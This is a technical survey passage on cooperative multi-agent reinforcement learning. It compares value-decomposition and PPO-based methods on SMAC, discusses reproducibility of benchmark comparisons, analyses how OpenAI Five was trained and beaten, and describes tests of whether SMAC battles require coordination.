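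A better-informed critic makes the advantages less noisy, but it does not separate one agent's contribution from another's. If the team gets an unexpected kill, MAPPO gives the Marine at the wall a positive advantage too.

| Method | What it learns | Extra information in training | How it assigns credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | one value function per agent | none | averaging over many battles |
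| IPPO | policy and local critic | none | averaging over many battles |
| VDN | individual values that add up to the team's | all agents' values | splitting the total |
| QMIX | individual values and a mixing network | all agents' values and the full state | splitting the total in a way that depends on the state |
| COMA | policy and a critic for joint actions | full state and all actions | comparing each action with the agent's alternatives |
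| MAPPO | policy and central critic | full state | averaging, with less noise |

### What parameter sharing hides

Parameter sharing, the usual choice in SMAC, speeds up learning because a single network trains on every agent's experience. Yu and colleagues used it in every task where the agents had the same observations and actions. But sharing makes "independent" learning less independent. The agents in Schroeder de Witt and colleagues' IPPO experiments shared both policy and critic weights, so whatever one learned, all of them learned. If two soldiers trained separately, one could settle on "Left first" and the other on "Right first", but two copies of one network will always agree if they have the same input and take their highest-valued action.

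Sharing a policy can also make coordination harder. When Left and Right each have 5 health, the two units should shoot different targets. If a shared policy shoots Left with probability p and the units' inputs are identical, they split their fire with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most ½. Researchers solve this by adding each agent's number to its input, so that one network can give agents 1 and 2 different roles.

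Papers use "IPPO" for different methods, so readers have to check each paper's definition. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) gives each agent its own policy, critic and reward. *Learning to Lead Themselves* (2025) lists a centralised critic input for its IPPO, which makes it MAPPO by Yu and colleagues' definition. If a method succeeds with shared weights, that is good evidence that one network can run a whole team, but weaker evidence that separate learners can find a common convention.

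### A game that QMIX gets wrong

The QTRAN paper uses a game with a single move to show the limits of VDN and QMIX. Two agents each choose A, B or C and receive the payoff in the table. Choosing A is like charging a strong enemy, which works only if both agents charge.

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
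| **Agent 1 plays C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

Early in training, both agents act at random. Against a random partner, A earns (8 − 12 − 12)/3 = −5.33 on average and B earns (−12 + 0 + 0)/3 = −4. A is the better choice only if the partner plays it with probability above 12/32, or 37.5%, and a random partner plays it with probability 33.3%. Each agent therefore learns to prefer B or C, which gives its partner even less reason to play A. Researchers call this failure *relative overgeneralisation*.

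The best additive fit to the nine payoffs gives (A, A) a value of −6.22, the lowest in the table, although it is the best joint action. QMIX is more flexible, but under its restriction the ranking of agent 1's actions cannot depend on what agent 2 does. That prevents an exact fit here, because A is better than B if the partner plays A and worse otherwise. If training has put A below B for both agents, QMIX's best fit is −8 (the average of 8 and four −12s) for all five cells that contain an A, and 0 for the other four.

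Even under this restriction, QMIX could avoid the mistake by representing 8 for (A, A) and −6 everywhere else, which fits the nine payoffs slightly better (a total squared error of 288 against 320). But training starts from random play, which pushes both agents away from A, and in the QTRAN experiment neither VDN nor QMIX found the best joint action.

Later methods solve this game, but each has drawbacks. QTRAN learns an unrestricted value for joint actions alongside a VDN-style sum. The sum must equal the unrestricted value at the joint action the agents would choose and be at least as high everywhere else. Individual values of 4 for A and 0 for B and C meet this requirement: the sum is 8 at (A, A), 4 where the true value is −12, and 0 where the true value is 0. Rashid and colleagues report that meeting the requirement exactly takes too much computation, and that the approximate version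 is hard to train and does poorly in SMAC. QPLEX, another value-decomposition method, learned a value of 7.98 for (A, A) in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization* (2020), so it too can represent the game. Its original version needed a mixing network of 476,000 weights in one SMAC battle, compared with 41,000 for QMIX. *Weighted QMIX* (2020) adds a second, unrestricted value network, which also has to be trained. MAVEN has the agents share a random signal at the start so that they explore together, which requires communication at the first step.

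Changing the reward takes fewer resources. Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used a version of the game that pays 12 for (A, A). When they softened the penalty from −12 to −0.5, QMIX found the best joint action. With a random partner, A then earns 3.67 on average and B earns −0.17, so exploration favors A. The researcher has to know which penalty is misleading the agents, which is easy in a table of nine numbers and much harder in a long battle.

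Policy methods can fall into the same trap, as IPPO did in a stag-hunting task that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tried. MAPPO updates all the agents at once, and each update ignores the changes its team-mates are making. HAPPO updates the agents one after another and corrects each update for the earlier ones. Le and Ta (2026) report in *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* that the noise in these corrections can grow exponentially with the number of agents. They limit the growth by clipping, and prove that their method approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. But (B, B) is also a Nash equilibrium of the game above, so approaching one does not guarantee the best joint action.

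This may not matter much in SMAC. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that a battle breaks one hard simultaneous choice into a series of easier ones, in which a unit can react to what its team-mates have begun. Hu and colleagues point to the reward, most of which comes from adding up the damage each unit does. If they are right, SMAC is a poor test of whether a method avoids the trap.

### Why published comparisons disagree

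In the original SMAC experiments, QMIX beat VDN, COMA and independent Q-learning. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues later reported that IPPO, which had no access to the full state, beat QMIX in three of the hardest battles and did far better than the published results for MAPPO. They asked whether the field had overrated central information. In 2021, Yu and colleagues found MAPPO and IPPO about equally strong, and Hu and colleagues raised QMIX's win rate in the same three battles from almost nothing to more than 90% by changing its settings.

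The table gives win rates in per cent. Besides corridor, it covers two battles. In one, six Hydralisks (a Zerg unit that shoots) fight eight Zealots. In the other, three Stalkers and five Zealots fight three Stalkers and six Zealots.

| Method and source | corridor | 6 Hydralisks v 8 Zealots | 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots v 3 Stalkers, 6 Zealots |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues | 80 | 60 | 90 |
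| MAPPO, another group's figures in the same paper | 0 | 9 | 80 |
| IPPO, Yu and colleagues | 98 | 84 | 83 |
| MAPPO, Yu and colleagues | 100 | 88 | 84 |
| QMIX, Yu and colleagues | 84 | 9 | 83 |
| QMIX with standard settings, Hu and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| QMIX tuned for each battle, Hu and colleagues | 100 | 93 | 93 |

MAPPO scores 0 or 100 in corridor, and QMIX scores 9 or 93 against the eight Zealots, depending on who ran the experiment. These gaps between results for the same method are larger than most gaps between methods.

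Small choices in training can produce large differences in results. Replacing RMSProp with Adam, another standard procedure for adjusting network weights, raised QMIX's win rate in the corridor battle from 0 to 100%. Letting QMIX explore for 500,000 steps instead of 100,000 added 38 percentage points against the eight Zealots, but at a million steps learning collapsed. Yu and colleagues found that MAPPO did best in 22 of 23 SMAC battles when they used each batch of battles whole. When they split each batch into four parts, MAPPO failed in every battle they selected for the test.

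Equal tuning is therefore essential, but it is hard to define because two searches of the same size can miss different good settings. Yu and colleagues tuned QMIX with a search of the same size as MAPPO's, but QMIX reached only 9% where Hu and colleagues got 93% with it.

Hu and colleagues also re-tested several methods whose inventors had reported beating QMIX. They gave all the methods similar implementation tricks and the same kind of search for settings, then tested them in nine hard battles. The reported improvements over QMIX disappeared. The average win rate over the nine battles was 94.3% for QMIX, 92.7% for Qatten, 91.9% for QPLEX, 90.4% for VDN, 89.8% for Weighted QMIX, and 24.1% for LICA, a policy method with no monotonic restriction. LICA's result needs some caution because they cut its critic from about 30 million weights to 389,000 to equalise network sizes. They also chose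 each method's settings on two of the nine battles.

The choice of battles can also decide a comparison. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, re-analysed the data from the original SMAC experiments. Over the full set of 14 battles, QMIX outperformed VDN. On a subset of six (two easy, two medium and two hard), the difference in performance disappeared and VDN learned faster. Subsets of this size and mix were normal in the literature, so a researcher following standard practice could have reported either result.

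In a review of 75 papers, a third gave no proper measure of uncertainty. About 40% of those from 2021 included no *ablation*, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see whether it caused the gain. Reported results for QMIX in one battle, MMM2, differed between papers even when every stated detail matched, including the game version and training time.

The ranking changes again in other games. In a football drill with three attackers against a defender and a goalkeeper, Yu and colleagues measured a success rate of 88% for MAPPO and 8% for QMIX. Football players see the full state, so MAPPO's central critic was the same as IPPO's critic. Their results are more informative about central critics in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25 in which players see everyone's cards except their own. With two players, MAPPO averaged 23.89 and IPPO 24.00, but with five,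 MAPPO averaged 23.04 and IPPO 20.75. A central critic seems to help when other players hold a lot of relevant information, which may be why it made so little difference in SMAC.

Poor comparisons still appear. *Learning to Lead Themselves* lists its own IPPO result, a 91% success rate in a simple world of moving particles, in the same table as published QMIX win rates from SMAC, such as 69% in MMM2. The two methods were tested on different games, so these figures don't show which is better.

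### How to run a fair comparison

Gorsane and colleagues proposed a standard protocol. The procedure below follows it closely, with additions from later work.

1. Choose the environments before seeing any results, and use every battle that the benchmark's designers list. Include more than one environment, and at least one in which agents must act on information that their team-mates lack.

2. Run the baselines again in the same code, with the same game version, similar network sizes and the same policy on parameter sharing. VDN, QMIX, IPPO and MAPPO cover the main families. Add the strongest published method of the same type as the new one.

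3. Give every method the same tuning budget, and report the search. In *Certifying cooperation* (2026), each of five algorithms got 75 trials on each of three sets of tasks, with four runs per trial, for 4,500 runs in all. The trials trained on one pool of 500 layouts and earned their scores on a separate pool. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for single agents that learn under safety limits, shows what is at stake. Lowering PPO's ε from 0.3 to 0.1 raised three methods from scores of 25–34 to about 81 on one task, which put them ahead of a rival that had been beating them.

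4. Train each method at least ten times from different random *seeds*, the numbers that determine the starting weights and the chance events in training. In *CRAX*, the 95% confidence interval extended about 90% of the average score to either side with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks it was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first few runs happened to agree. Even ten may be too few in a hard battle. Yu and colleagues' IPPO runs against the eight Zealots had a standard deviation of 33 points, and at that spread a standard interval from ten runs is still about 24 points either way.

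5. Test the policies every 10,000 steps over 32 battles, then test the best policy of each run again over 320 new ones. If a team's true win rate is 80%, chance gives a result from 32 battles a standard error of 7 points, and one from 320 battles 2 points. The fresh battles also remove the advantage of having picked the luckiest score.

6. Show performance against both the number of steps and the computing time. Gorsane and colleagues suggest 2 million steps for off-policy methods and 20 million for on-policy ones, since on-policy steps are often cheaper. That is reasonable if the simulator is fast, but it favours MAPPO and IPPO if game experience is the scarce resource.

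7. Report every battle separately as well as an overall figure with a 95% interval. For the overall figure, Gorsane and colleagues recommend the *interquartile mean*, which drops the top and bottom quarter of the scores and averages the rest. To get the interval, draw new samples of runs from the existing ones within each battle, recompute the figure thousands of times, and take the middle 95% of the results.

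8. Remove the new parts of the method one at a time, and publish the code, the settings and the raw scores.

On the original SMAC, doing ten runs per battle instead of five doubles the time needed to test one method on all 14 battles, to between seven and thirteen weeks on one graphics processor, before any tuning. This is a strong argument for fast simulators such as SMAX, even though they simplify the game. Researchers often use fewer runs. For example, Panda, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Bridge*, tested MAPPO and QMIX on their new StarCraft II maps with three seeds each.

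### Which methods lead now

No method is best in every test, but MAPPO and IPPO are the usual starting points. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025), a benchmark in which agents survive and build together in an open world, uses MAPPO as its main baseline, alongside IPPO and a fast form of Q-learning that adds up values as VDN does. *TABX* (2026), a simulator for small battles, reports strong results for MAPPO and IPPO in most scenarios, with IPPO ahead in three. It also reports that QMIX did better than independent Q-learning in several scenarios. These results are useful because neither paper was promoting one of the methods it compared.

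Newer methods mostly extend the old ones. In *Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026), each agent summarises its history as a few concepts, and the method still combines the agents' individual values with VDN's sum or QMIX's mixing network. Le and Ta report that their clipped version of HAPPO beat the methods they tested against in most environments. Son and colleagues' 2026 exploration method, which uses PPO-style policy updates, also beat the methods it was compared with. In each case the inventors ran the comparison, as did the inventors of the QMIX variants that lost their lead when Hu and colleagues tuned all the methods alike. An independent re-test would therefore be more useful than another win reported by a method's inventors.

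SMAC no longer distinguishes well between good methods. Gorsane and colleagues found that by 2021 the best published win rates were at or near 100% in most of its popular battles, and Panda and colleagues now describe it as close to saturation. A new method can improve on earlier results only in the few hardest battles, where results also vary the most between runs. Even policies that ignore what happens in the game can win some of the other battles.

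## How OpenAI Five was trained and what its wins show

OpenAI trained its Dota 2 system, OpenAI Five, with PPO, the method behind IPPO and MAPPO, but on a far larger scale than any SMAC experiment. The system beat the world champions in April 2019. Berner and colleagues describe its design in unusual detail, including the parts they wrote by hand and some experiments they did not run. These details matter for judging whether the wins show teamwork among five agents.

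### One network, copied five times

Copies of one neural network with about 159 million weights control the five heroes on a team. An LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, accounts for 84% of the weights and gives each copy its own memory of the game. At every step, a copy receives roughly 16,000 values and chooses an action, such as moving, attacking or casting a spell, along with a target. The values describe up to 189 units, with extra detail about the ten heroes, their items and their spells. When the fog of war hides an enemy hero, the copy keeps receiving the values from the last moment the team saw it.

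Nearly all of these values are the same for all five heroes. The few that differ are a small map of the hero's surroundings, its previous action, and features such as its distance from every other unit. Another input identifies the hero that the copy controls, which lets identical copies behave differently.

The same network also predicts future reward, so the method is close to IPPO with shared weights. However, each hero sees almost everything its team can see, so the critic is not really local.

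In 80% of the training games, the newest version of the network played both sides. In the other 20% it faced an older version, so that it would still be able to beat strategies it no longer met when playing itself. Each old version i had a score q_i, and the system picked it with a probability p_i proportional to e^(q_i). If the newest version won, the old version's score fell by 0.01/(N·p_i), where N is the number of old versions. Dividing by p_i made up for rarely chosen versions having fewer chances to lose. If the old version won, its score stayed the same. Over time, the system therefore mostly picked old versions that could still win.

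The training run lasted from June 30, 2018 to April 22, 2019, with about 180 days of actual training. OpenAI (2019) put the total experience at about 45,000 years of Dota. By the match against the champions, the run had used about 770 petaflop/s-days, which is 770 days of computing at a quadrillion operations per second. This figure covers only the processors that updated the weights, which accounted for roughly 30% of the cost. Choosing actions during the training games and running the games themselves each cost about as much.

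Dota 2 and the network both changed several times during those ten months. OpenAI kept the trained weights through each change with a set of techniques it called *surgery*, which it performed more than twenty times. To add a new input, for example, the team connected it with weights of zero. The network then behaved exactly as before, and further training could adjust those weights if the input proved useful.

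### What the programmers decided

OpenAI Five played a restricted version of Dota 2. It could use 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and OpenAI removed the items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written rules determined which items the heroes bought, which items they kept ready for use, and the order in which they improved their abilities. Rules also controlled the courier, a unit that carries purchases to the heroes.

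One of these rules determined which heroes bought shared items such as *wards*, which reveal part of the map. It relied on the network's prediction of how the five heroes would rank in wealth at the end of the game. In human teams, the poorest heroes usually buy these items. Since the heroes were following a script when they spent gold on wards, these purchases are not evidence that they had learned to make sacrifices for the team.

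OpenAI used some of the scripts for convenience. In a question-and-answer session on Reddit in April 2019, the developers said that the network had learned to manage its inventory about as well as the script did. They returned to the script because training had become unstable in the weeks before the championship match.

The limit on heroes matters more. A commenter in the same session calculated that 17 heroes allow 6,188 line-ups of five, compared with 167,549,733 for the full roster. OpenAI Five could practise with every line-up it would meet, while people who play the full game regularly face new combinations. OpenAI tried to expand the pool to 25 heroes, but play with the added heroes had reached only about the 95th percentile of players when time ran out. In a small experiment, Berner and colleagues found that training with 80 heroes slowed early learning by only about 20%. The failed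 expansion suggests that the slowdown is much greater near the professional level.

### Rewards for more than winning

In a game as long as Dota 2, a reward given only for winning provides very little guidance about any single action, so OpenAI added rewards for things that players generally consider good. The table lists some of them.

| Event | Reward | Who earns it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | every hero on the team |
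| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5, depending on the tower | every hero on the team |
| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | the hero that gains it |
| Gaining experience | 0.002 per point | the hero that gains it |
| Dying | −1 | the hero that dies |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | the hero that makes the kill |

The penalty for a kill partly offsets the rewards for the gold and experience that the kill also brings, which keeps the total from becoming too large. OpenAI also subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward, so that one side could gain only at the other's expense. Heroes grow so strong over a game that late events would otherwise dominate training, so OpenAI multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for every ten minutes of play. After 30 minutes, destroying a tower earned about a fifth of its original reward.

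Berner and colleagues also trained a small version of OpenAI Five whose reward depended only on winning or losing. They measured its skill with TrueSkill, a rating system in which random play scores 0 and a team rated about 8.3 points above its opponent wins 80% of games. This version reached 155, well above a hand-written bot rated at roughly 100, but needed much more training than a version with the full set of rewards. It played the opening less effectively but learned to coordinate fights later in the game. Since all five heroes received the same reward, they must have learned to coordinate without any individual incentive.

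### Team spirit

Most of the rewards for gold, experience and survival go to individual heroes, which creates a conflict of interest. A hero that leaves a creep's gold to a team-mate helps the team but gives up a reward of its own. OpenAI controlled this conflict with a setting called *team spirit*, written τ. If hero i earns ρ_i and the team's average is mean(ρ), the hero receives

r_i = (1 − τ)ρ_i + τ·mean(ρ).

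Suppose one hero earns 5 and the other four earn 0, so the average is 1. With team spirit at τ = 0.3, the first hero receives 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8, and each of the others receives 0.3. At τ = 1, all five receive 1. The total is 5 in both cases, so team spirit changes only each hero's share.

The formula also shows when a hero gains by leaving a reward to a team-mate. A hero that takes a reward of x for itself receives (1 − τ)x + τx/5. If it lets a team-mate earn y instead, it receives τy/5, which is larger only if y is more than (5 − 4τ)/τ times x. That ratio is about 12.7 at τ = 0.3, 2.25 at τ = 0.8 and 1 at τ = 1. This comparison counts only the immediate reward and ignores any effect on the chance of winning. When τ is below 1, the heroes are in a mixed-motive game, even though they share the goal of winning.

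OpenAI nevertheless started training at τ = 0.3, because sharing makes credit assignment harder. A low τ gives each hero a clearer signal about its own play while it is still learning to move and fight. OpenAI then raised τ to 1.0 during the run.

Berner and colleagues tested several values of τ in small runs that covered only the early part of training. At first, learning was fastest with τ = 0. By the time the networks reached ratings of 150 and 175, τ = 0.5 was fastest. OpenAI Five had a rating of 254 when it beat the champions, far beyond the range of this test. Berner and colleagues expected τ = 1.0 to be best late in training, since it rewards the success of the whole team, but they did not test this.

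### From five losses to the championship

The table shows OpenAI Five's games against strong teams from August 2018 onwards, as Berner and colleagues list them.

| Date | Opponent | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 5, 2018 | five commentators and former professionals | 2 | 1 |
| August 9, 2018 | Team Secret | 1 | 2 |
| August 22–23, 2018 | paiN Gaming and a team of Chinese stars, one game each | 0 | 2 |
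| October 5, 2018 | Team Lithium | 3 | 0 |
| January 16, 2019 | SG Esports | 4 | 0 |
| February 1, 2019 | Alliance | 3 | 0 |
| April 13, 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2 | 0 |

The two defeats in late August took place on stage at The International, the game's world championship. The Wire reported that OpenAI Five's heroes tended to stay together when they should have split up, but coordinated flawlessly once they fought as a group. The developers had seen a similar habit in training, where all five heroes would gather on one of the three paths and fight whatever came along. They responded by assigning heroes to paths at random and penalising those that left, but a later experiment showed little benefit.

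In *The International 2018* (2018), OpenAI blamed the defeats on too little training, bugs and the remaining scripts, not on a recent rule change that had replaced each hero's own invulnerable courier with a single vulnerable one for the team. The training run then continued for another eight months. OpenAI attributed the later victories to an eightfold increase in training compute, and reported that the version that beat OG won 99.9% of its games against the version that had lost in August. That figure somewhat exaggerates the improvement, because the two versions played on an edition of Dota 2 that only the newer one had trained on.

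The contest begins before the game, when the teams take turns picking heroes from the pool. OpenAI's program could look up the network's predicted chance of winning for all 4.9 million possible pairs of line-ups, and it made the pick with the best worst-case outcome. In the first game against OG, the predicted chance rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after OG's first pick. A bad line-up could greatly reduce the program's chances. In the game it lost on August 5, the audience had deliberately chosen poor heroes for it, and the network's predicted chance of winning was 2.9% before the start (OpenAI, 2018).

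Good hero picks explain only part of the improvement. In the autumn and winter, OpenAI Five won three games with the type of pre-set line-up used at The International and two in which both teams had the same heroes.

OpenAI Five's two wins over OG, together with the ten straight wins before them, are strong evidence that it could play its restricted version of Dota 2 at the highest professional level. The two wins alone are a small sample, since a team equal to OG would win both games a quarter of the time.

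### What beat it in public

Noam Brown, who had worked on superhuman poker programs, told MIT Technology Review in 2018 that people might find exploitable weaknesses in OpenAI Five if they had enough time. After the OG match, the researcher Alex Irpan predicted that somebody would find a simple trick that the system struggled with, and he expected every professional team to try (Irpan, 2019). OpenAI then tested this by letting anyone play against the system from April 18 to 21, 2019.

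In this event, called the Arena, 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games. OpenAI Five won 7,215 and lost 42, a win rate of 99.4%. But people abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, sometimes right after the heroes had been picked. Without those games, the record is 4,075 wins in 4,117 games, or about 99.0%. Many players presumably left because they were losing, so the lower figure may slightly understate how well OpenAI Five played.

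One team did much better than average, winning ten of the 42 games that humans won against OpenAI Five, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). ONE Esports reported that the team won all ten in a row with the same strategy. Even a team with a 50% chance of winning each game would win ten in a row only about once in a thousand attempts, so this team had very probably found a weakness in the system.

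Its players spread out along the paths, attacked buildings and avoided fighting OpenAI Five's heroes. They killed enemy creeps before the creeps could reach their base, which made their buildings harder to destroy. They also used invisibility, which OpenAI Five handled badly, to escape ambushes and make hit-and-run attacks on buildings. Once they exposed the ancient, they destroyed it quickly with items chosen for damaging buildings, and OpenAI Five's heroes were slow to defend it.

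This strategy exploited the habit observers had noticed the previous August. Five heroes that win by fighting together have to split up when their opponents attack several places at once, and decide who goes where. Dividing the team well is as much a part of coordination as attacking one target together. Spectators in the Reddit session also thought that OpenAI Five anticipated unseen enemies poorly, though one of its developers replied that the network's reasoning might not resemble a person's.

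In GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, OpenAI's chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, drew the more favourable conclusion that nobody had found the easily repeated exploits that work against hand-written bots. This is fair for most players, since only 29 of the 3,193 teams won a game. But the ten-game streak shows that a high win rate against thousands of opponents does not rule out a strategy that beats the system repeatedly.

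### Training it again

After the Arena, OpenAI trained a second network from scratch, using the final design from the start. This run, called Rerun, took two months and about 150 petaflop/s-days of compute, a fifth of what the original used. It won more than 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five and was still improving when OpenAI stopped it.

Rerun shows that the original result was not luck and that the same method could produce a stronger player. Berner and colleagues conclude that repeated surgery had made OpenAI Five weaker than it would have been if trained from scratch. Rerun's wins over the original do not show that it would have beaten OG by a wider margin or resisted the strategy from the Arena. Both networks learned through self-play, and the policies in Google Research Football showed that beating one opponent heavily does not guarantee good results against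 another.

Team spirit had reached only 0.8 when Rerun ended. At that setting, a hero still gained more by taking a reward itself unless a team-mate could earn more than 2.25 times as much. Rerun surpassed OpenAI Five anyway, so complete sharing was not necessary to do so. It might still have helped, because the two runs differed in many other ways.

The Divine Rapier, a valuable weapon that drops when its owner dies and can then be picked up by any hero, caused trouble that may have come from incomplete reward sharing. When OpenAI made it available in Rerun, the network's skill declined, and removing the weapon solved the problem. In the original run, OpenAI had added it only after τ reached 1. Berner and colleagues suspect that when τ is lower, a weapon that can pass from one hero to another makes a hero's reward too erratic to predict.

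### One agent or five?

OpenAI's descriptions of how the heroes worked together changed. Its June 2018 statement that there was no explicit communication channel described the system as of June 6. A diagram of the same date showed no connection between the five copies (OpenAI, 2018). The statement was correct for that version, but the training run that led to the victory over OG had not yet begun.

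A diagram dated August 6, also from OpenAI (2018), includes a step labelled "max-pool across Players", and the final system had such a step too. GamesBeat's April 2019 report that the heroes could not communicate was therefore out of date, at least if communication includes passing numbers between the networks.

In the final system, each copy condenses its inputs into a long list of numbers. In the first quarter of the list, the system replaces each number with the largest value that any of the five copies has at that position. If a position holds 0.9 for one hero and 0.1 for the other four, all five continue with 0.9. This happens at every step, in matches as well as in training, and comes before the LSTM, so the copies share information about their current inputs but not their memories. Berner and colleagues included this sharing so that a hero could respond to inputs that only a team-mate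 had.

OpenAI Five therefore did not meet the strict definition of decentralised execution, but the pooling step may have mattered little in practice because the heroes had so few private inputs. A hero's distance from an enemy, for example, could be worked out from positions that the whole team could see. Its previous action was probably the most informative private input, but team-mates could often infer that too. Irpan (2018), writing about the June version, pointed out that if a team-mate has just lost mana (the energy for spells) and one of its spells has become unavailable, it must have cast that spell. Berner and colleagues thought the private inputs might be unnecessary but did not test the system without them, and they report no run without the pooling step.

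The result can reasonably be called coordination, because the five copies choose their actions separately and simultaneously, without knowing what the others will choose. They can make the same mistake as the two units that shoot at Left and Right, and training has to teach them not to. They also learned to divide up work. During the first game against OG, OpenAI read out each hero's prediction of whether it would help destroy a particular building. For some buildings, all five heroes correctly predicted that they would. For others, one or two were busy elsewhere on the map and predicted that they would not. During training, the heroes also learned to let the strongest among them collect more of the team's resources, as human teams do. The professional commentator William "Blitz" Lee, who had played against the June version, called its teamwork "just overwhelming".

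But OpenAI Five also resembles a single player controlling five heroes. The copies have the same weights and almost the same information, so each has what it needs to predict what the others are likely to do. Each copy can arrive at the plan that a single player with the team's view of the map could make for all five heroes, then carry out its own part. This removes most of what makes a Dec-POMDP harder than a POMDP. Using five copies is still practical because, if each hero has at least 8,000 possible actions, a single player choosing for all five at once would face more than 10¹⁹ combinations.

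The second description more accurately reflects what the wins show about teamwork. The wins are strong evidence that self-play can teach separate decision-makers to time their actions and divide up tasks when they share nearly all their information. They provide very little evidence about agents that see different things and have to work out what their partners know, because OpenAI Five's heroes rarely faced that problem. The heroes also didn't have to agree on conventions with a stranger during training, since every team-mate was a copy of the same network.

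The comparison with OG has a similar weakness, because OG's five players had to tell each other what they noticed on their separate screens and OpenAI Five's heroes did not. Some of OpenAI Five's apparent advantage in teamwork may have come from this difference. Limiting each hero to what fits on one player's screen and removing the pooling step would give a much closer comparison.

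## Checking that a task cannot be won without coordination

OpenAI Five's wins could not show how much its heroes depended on one another, because a match against professionals has no control condition. In a small benchmark, researchers can create one by removing something that a coordinating team should need, such as its view of the battle, and then training or testing the team again. If the team still wins as often, the benchmark did not require what they removed.

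### A team that plays blind

If a battle always starts the same way and the same actions always have the same effects, a team can win by memorising one good sequence of actions. An *open-loop policy* can only follow a memorised sequence, because it chooses actions using just the time step and the agent's identity. At step 12, for example, agent 3 follows the same instruction whether it faces six enemies or none.

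Ellis and colleagues trained blind policies on SMAC with both MAPPO and QMIX and compared them with ordinary ones. The blind policies received only the time step and the agent's number, while the ordinary policies received the usual observations plus the time step. In both cases, training could still use the full state. Each run lasted 10 million steps, with three seeds. They tried blind QMIX only on the maps that blind MAPPO had not completely solved.

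On four maps, blind MAPPO did as well as ordinary MAPPO. On three of these, identical armies of Stalkers and Zealots fight each other, and one of the three adds a Colossus (a powerful walking machine) to each side. The fourth is a battle between two swarms of Zerglings and Banelings, which explode on contact. When eight Marines fought nine, or 27 fought 30, the blind teams did clearly worse than ordinary teams but still won often. Both blind methods failed to learn a good policy on only four maps: corridor, five Marines against six, six Hydralisks against eight Zealots, and three Stalkers and five Zealots against three Stalkers and six Zealots.

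When two Colossi fought 64 Zerglings, blind agents, which can't observe the game, learned nothing when trained with MAPPO but did well with QMIX. A blind team's win therefore proves that a map can be won without observations, but a loss may only mean that the training method was wrong.

A blind team can still focus its fire, because its agents can learn in training that all five Marines shoot enemy 2 at step 12, as with the "Left first" convention for two units. But the team cannot respond when a team-mate dies early or an enemy turns up somewhere else. A well-rehearsed joint plan may help on the maps that blind teams win, but winning them does not require agents to coordinate as events unfold.

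These policies were also only partly blind, because they kept SMAC's mask of available actions, which rules out attacks on enemies beyond shooting range. Suppose a policy ranks attacking enemy 3 first, attacking enemy 5 second and walking east third. Its Marine walks east until enemy 3 or 5 comes within range and then opens fire, so its actions still depend on where the enemies are. A stricter test would also remove the mask, and some of the blind teams would probably win less often without it.

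### Hiding features from the learned values

The second test measures how much a team's learned values depend on what is happening in the battle. Ellis and colleagues trained three ordinary QMIX teams per map and recorded 12,288 battles by each, along with the team value that QMIX assigned at every step. They then set some of the recorded features to zero and trained a new network to predict the same values from the remaining features. They trained it on 8,192 of the battles and measured its error on the other 4,096. With every feature hidden, the network could use only the elapsed time.

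The table gives the typical error as a percentage of the average value. The last three rows come from SMACv2, which Ellis and colleagues built in response.

| Battle | Nothing hidden | Team-mates hidden | Enemies hidden | Everything hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Colossi v 64 Zerglings | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| corridor | 4 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots v 3 Stalkers, 6 Zealots | 4 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
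| 5 Marines v 6 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 21 |
| SMACv2, 5 Protoss v 5 | 6 | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| SMACv2, 5 Terran v 5 | 9 | 15 | 15 | 24 |
| SMACv2, 5 Zerg v 5 | 16 | 20 | 23 | 33 |

On seven of the nine SMAC maps tested, elapsed time alone predicted the team's value with an error below 10%. The results with team-mates hidden are the most relevant to teamwork. With two Colossi, hiding the partner made almost no difference, so what one Colossus did barely affected the value that QMIX had learned.

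Comparing the columns is better than reading the last one alone, because some values are hard to predict even when nothing is hidden. Hiding everything added at most about 7 percentage points on any SMAC map and at least 12 on the SMACv2 maps.

This test is weaker evidence than the first. If shooting has a value of 10.0 and retreating 9.8, a prediction that is off by 5% doesn't show which is better. In corridor, predictions from the clock were within 8% of the values, yet no blind team learned to win there. The recorded battles also come from trained teams, which tend to win in much the same way, so the test shows little about what a team needs to see once a battle goes wrong.

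### Why hidden information can lose its force

SMAC units see only what is near them, but when every battle unfolds in the same way, they can learn the rest in training.

The problem is much easier in a game without chance. In the Dec-POMDP example, two agents each choose between two actions five times, and they have about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ pairs of policies. Without chance, a given pair of deterministic policies always produces the same history for each agent, so only the five actions along that history matter. That leaves 2⁵ = 32 sequences per agent, or 1,024 pairs, and a computer can try them all.

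Randomness is necessary for hidden information to matter, but not sufficient. SMAC's armies start so close together that an agent can walk towards the fighting and attack an enemy it sees, without any information from its team-mates.

### Random teams and starting positions

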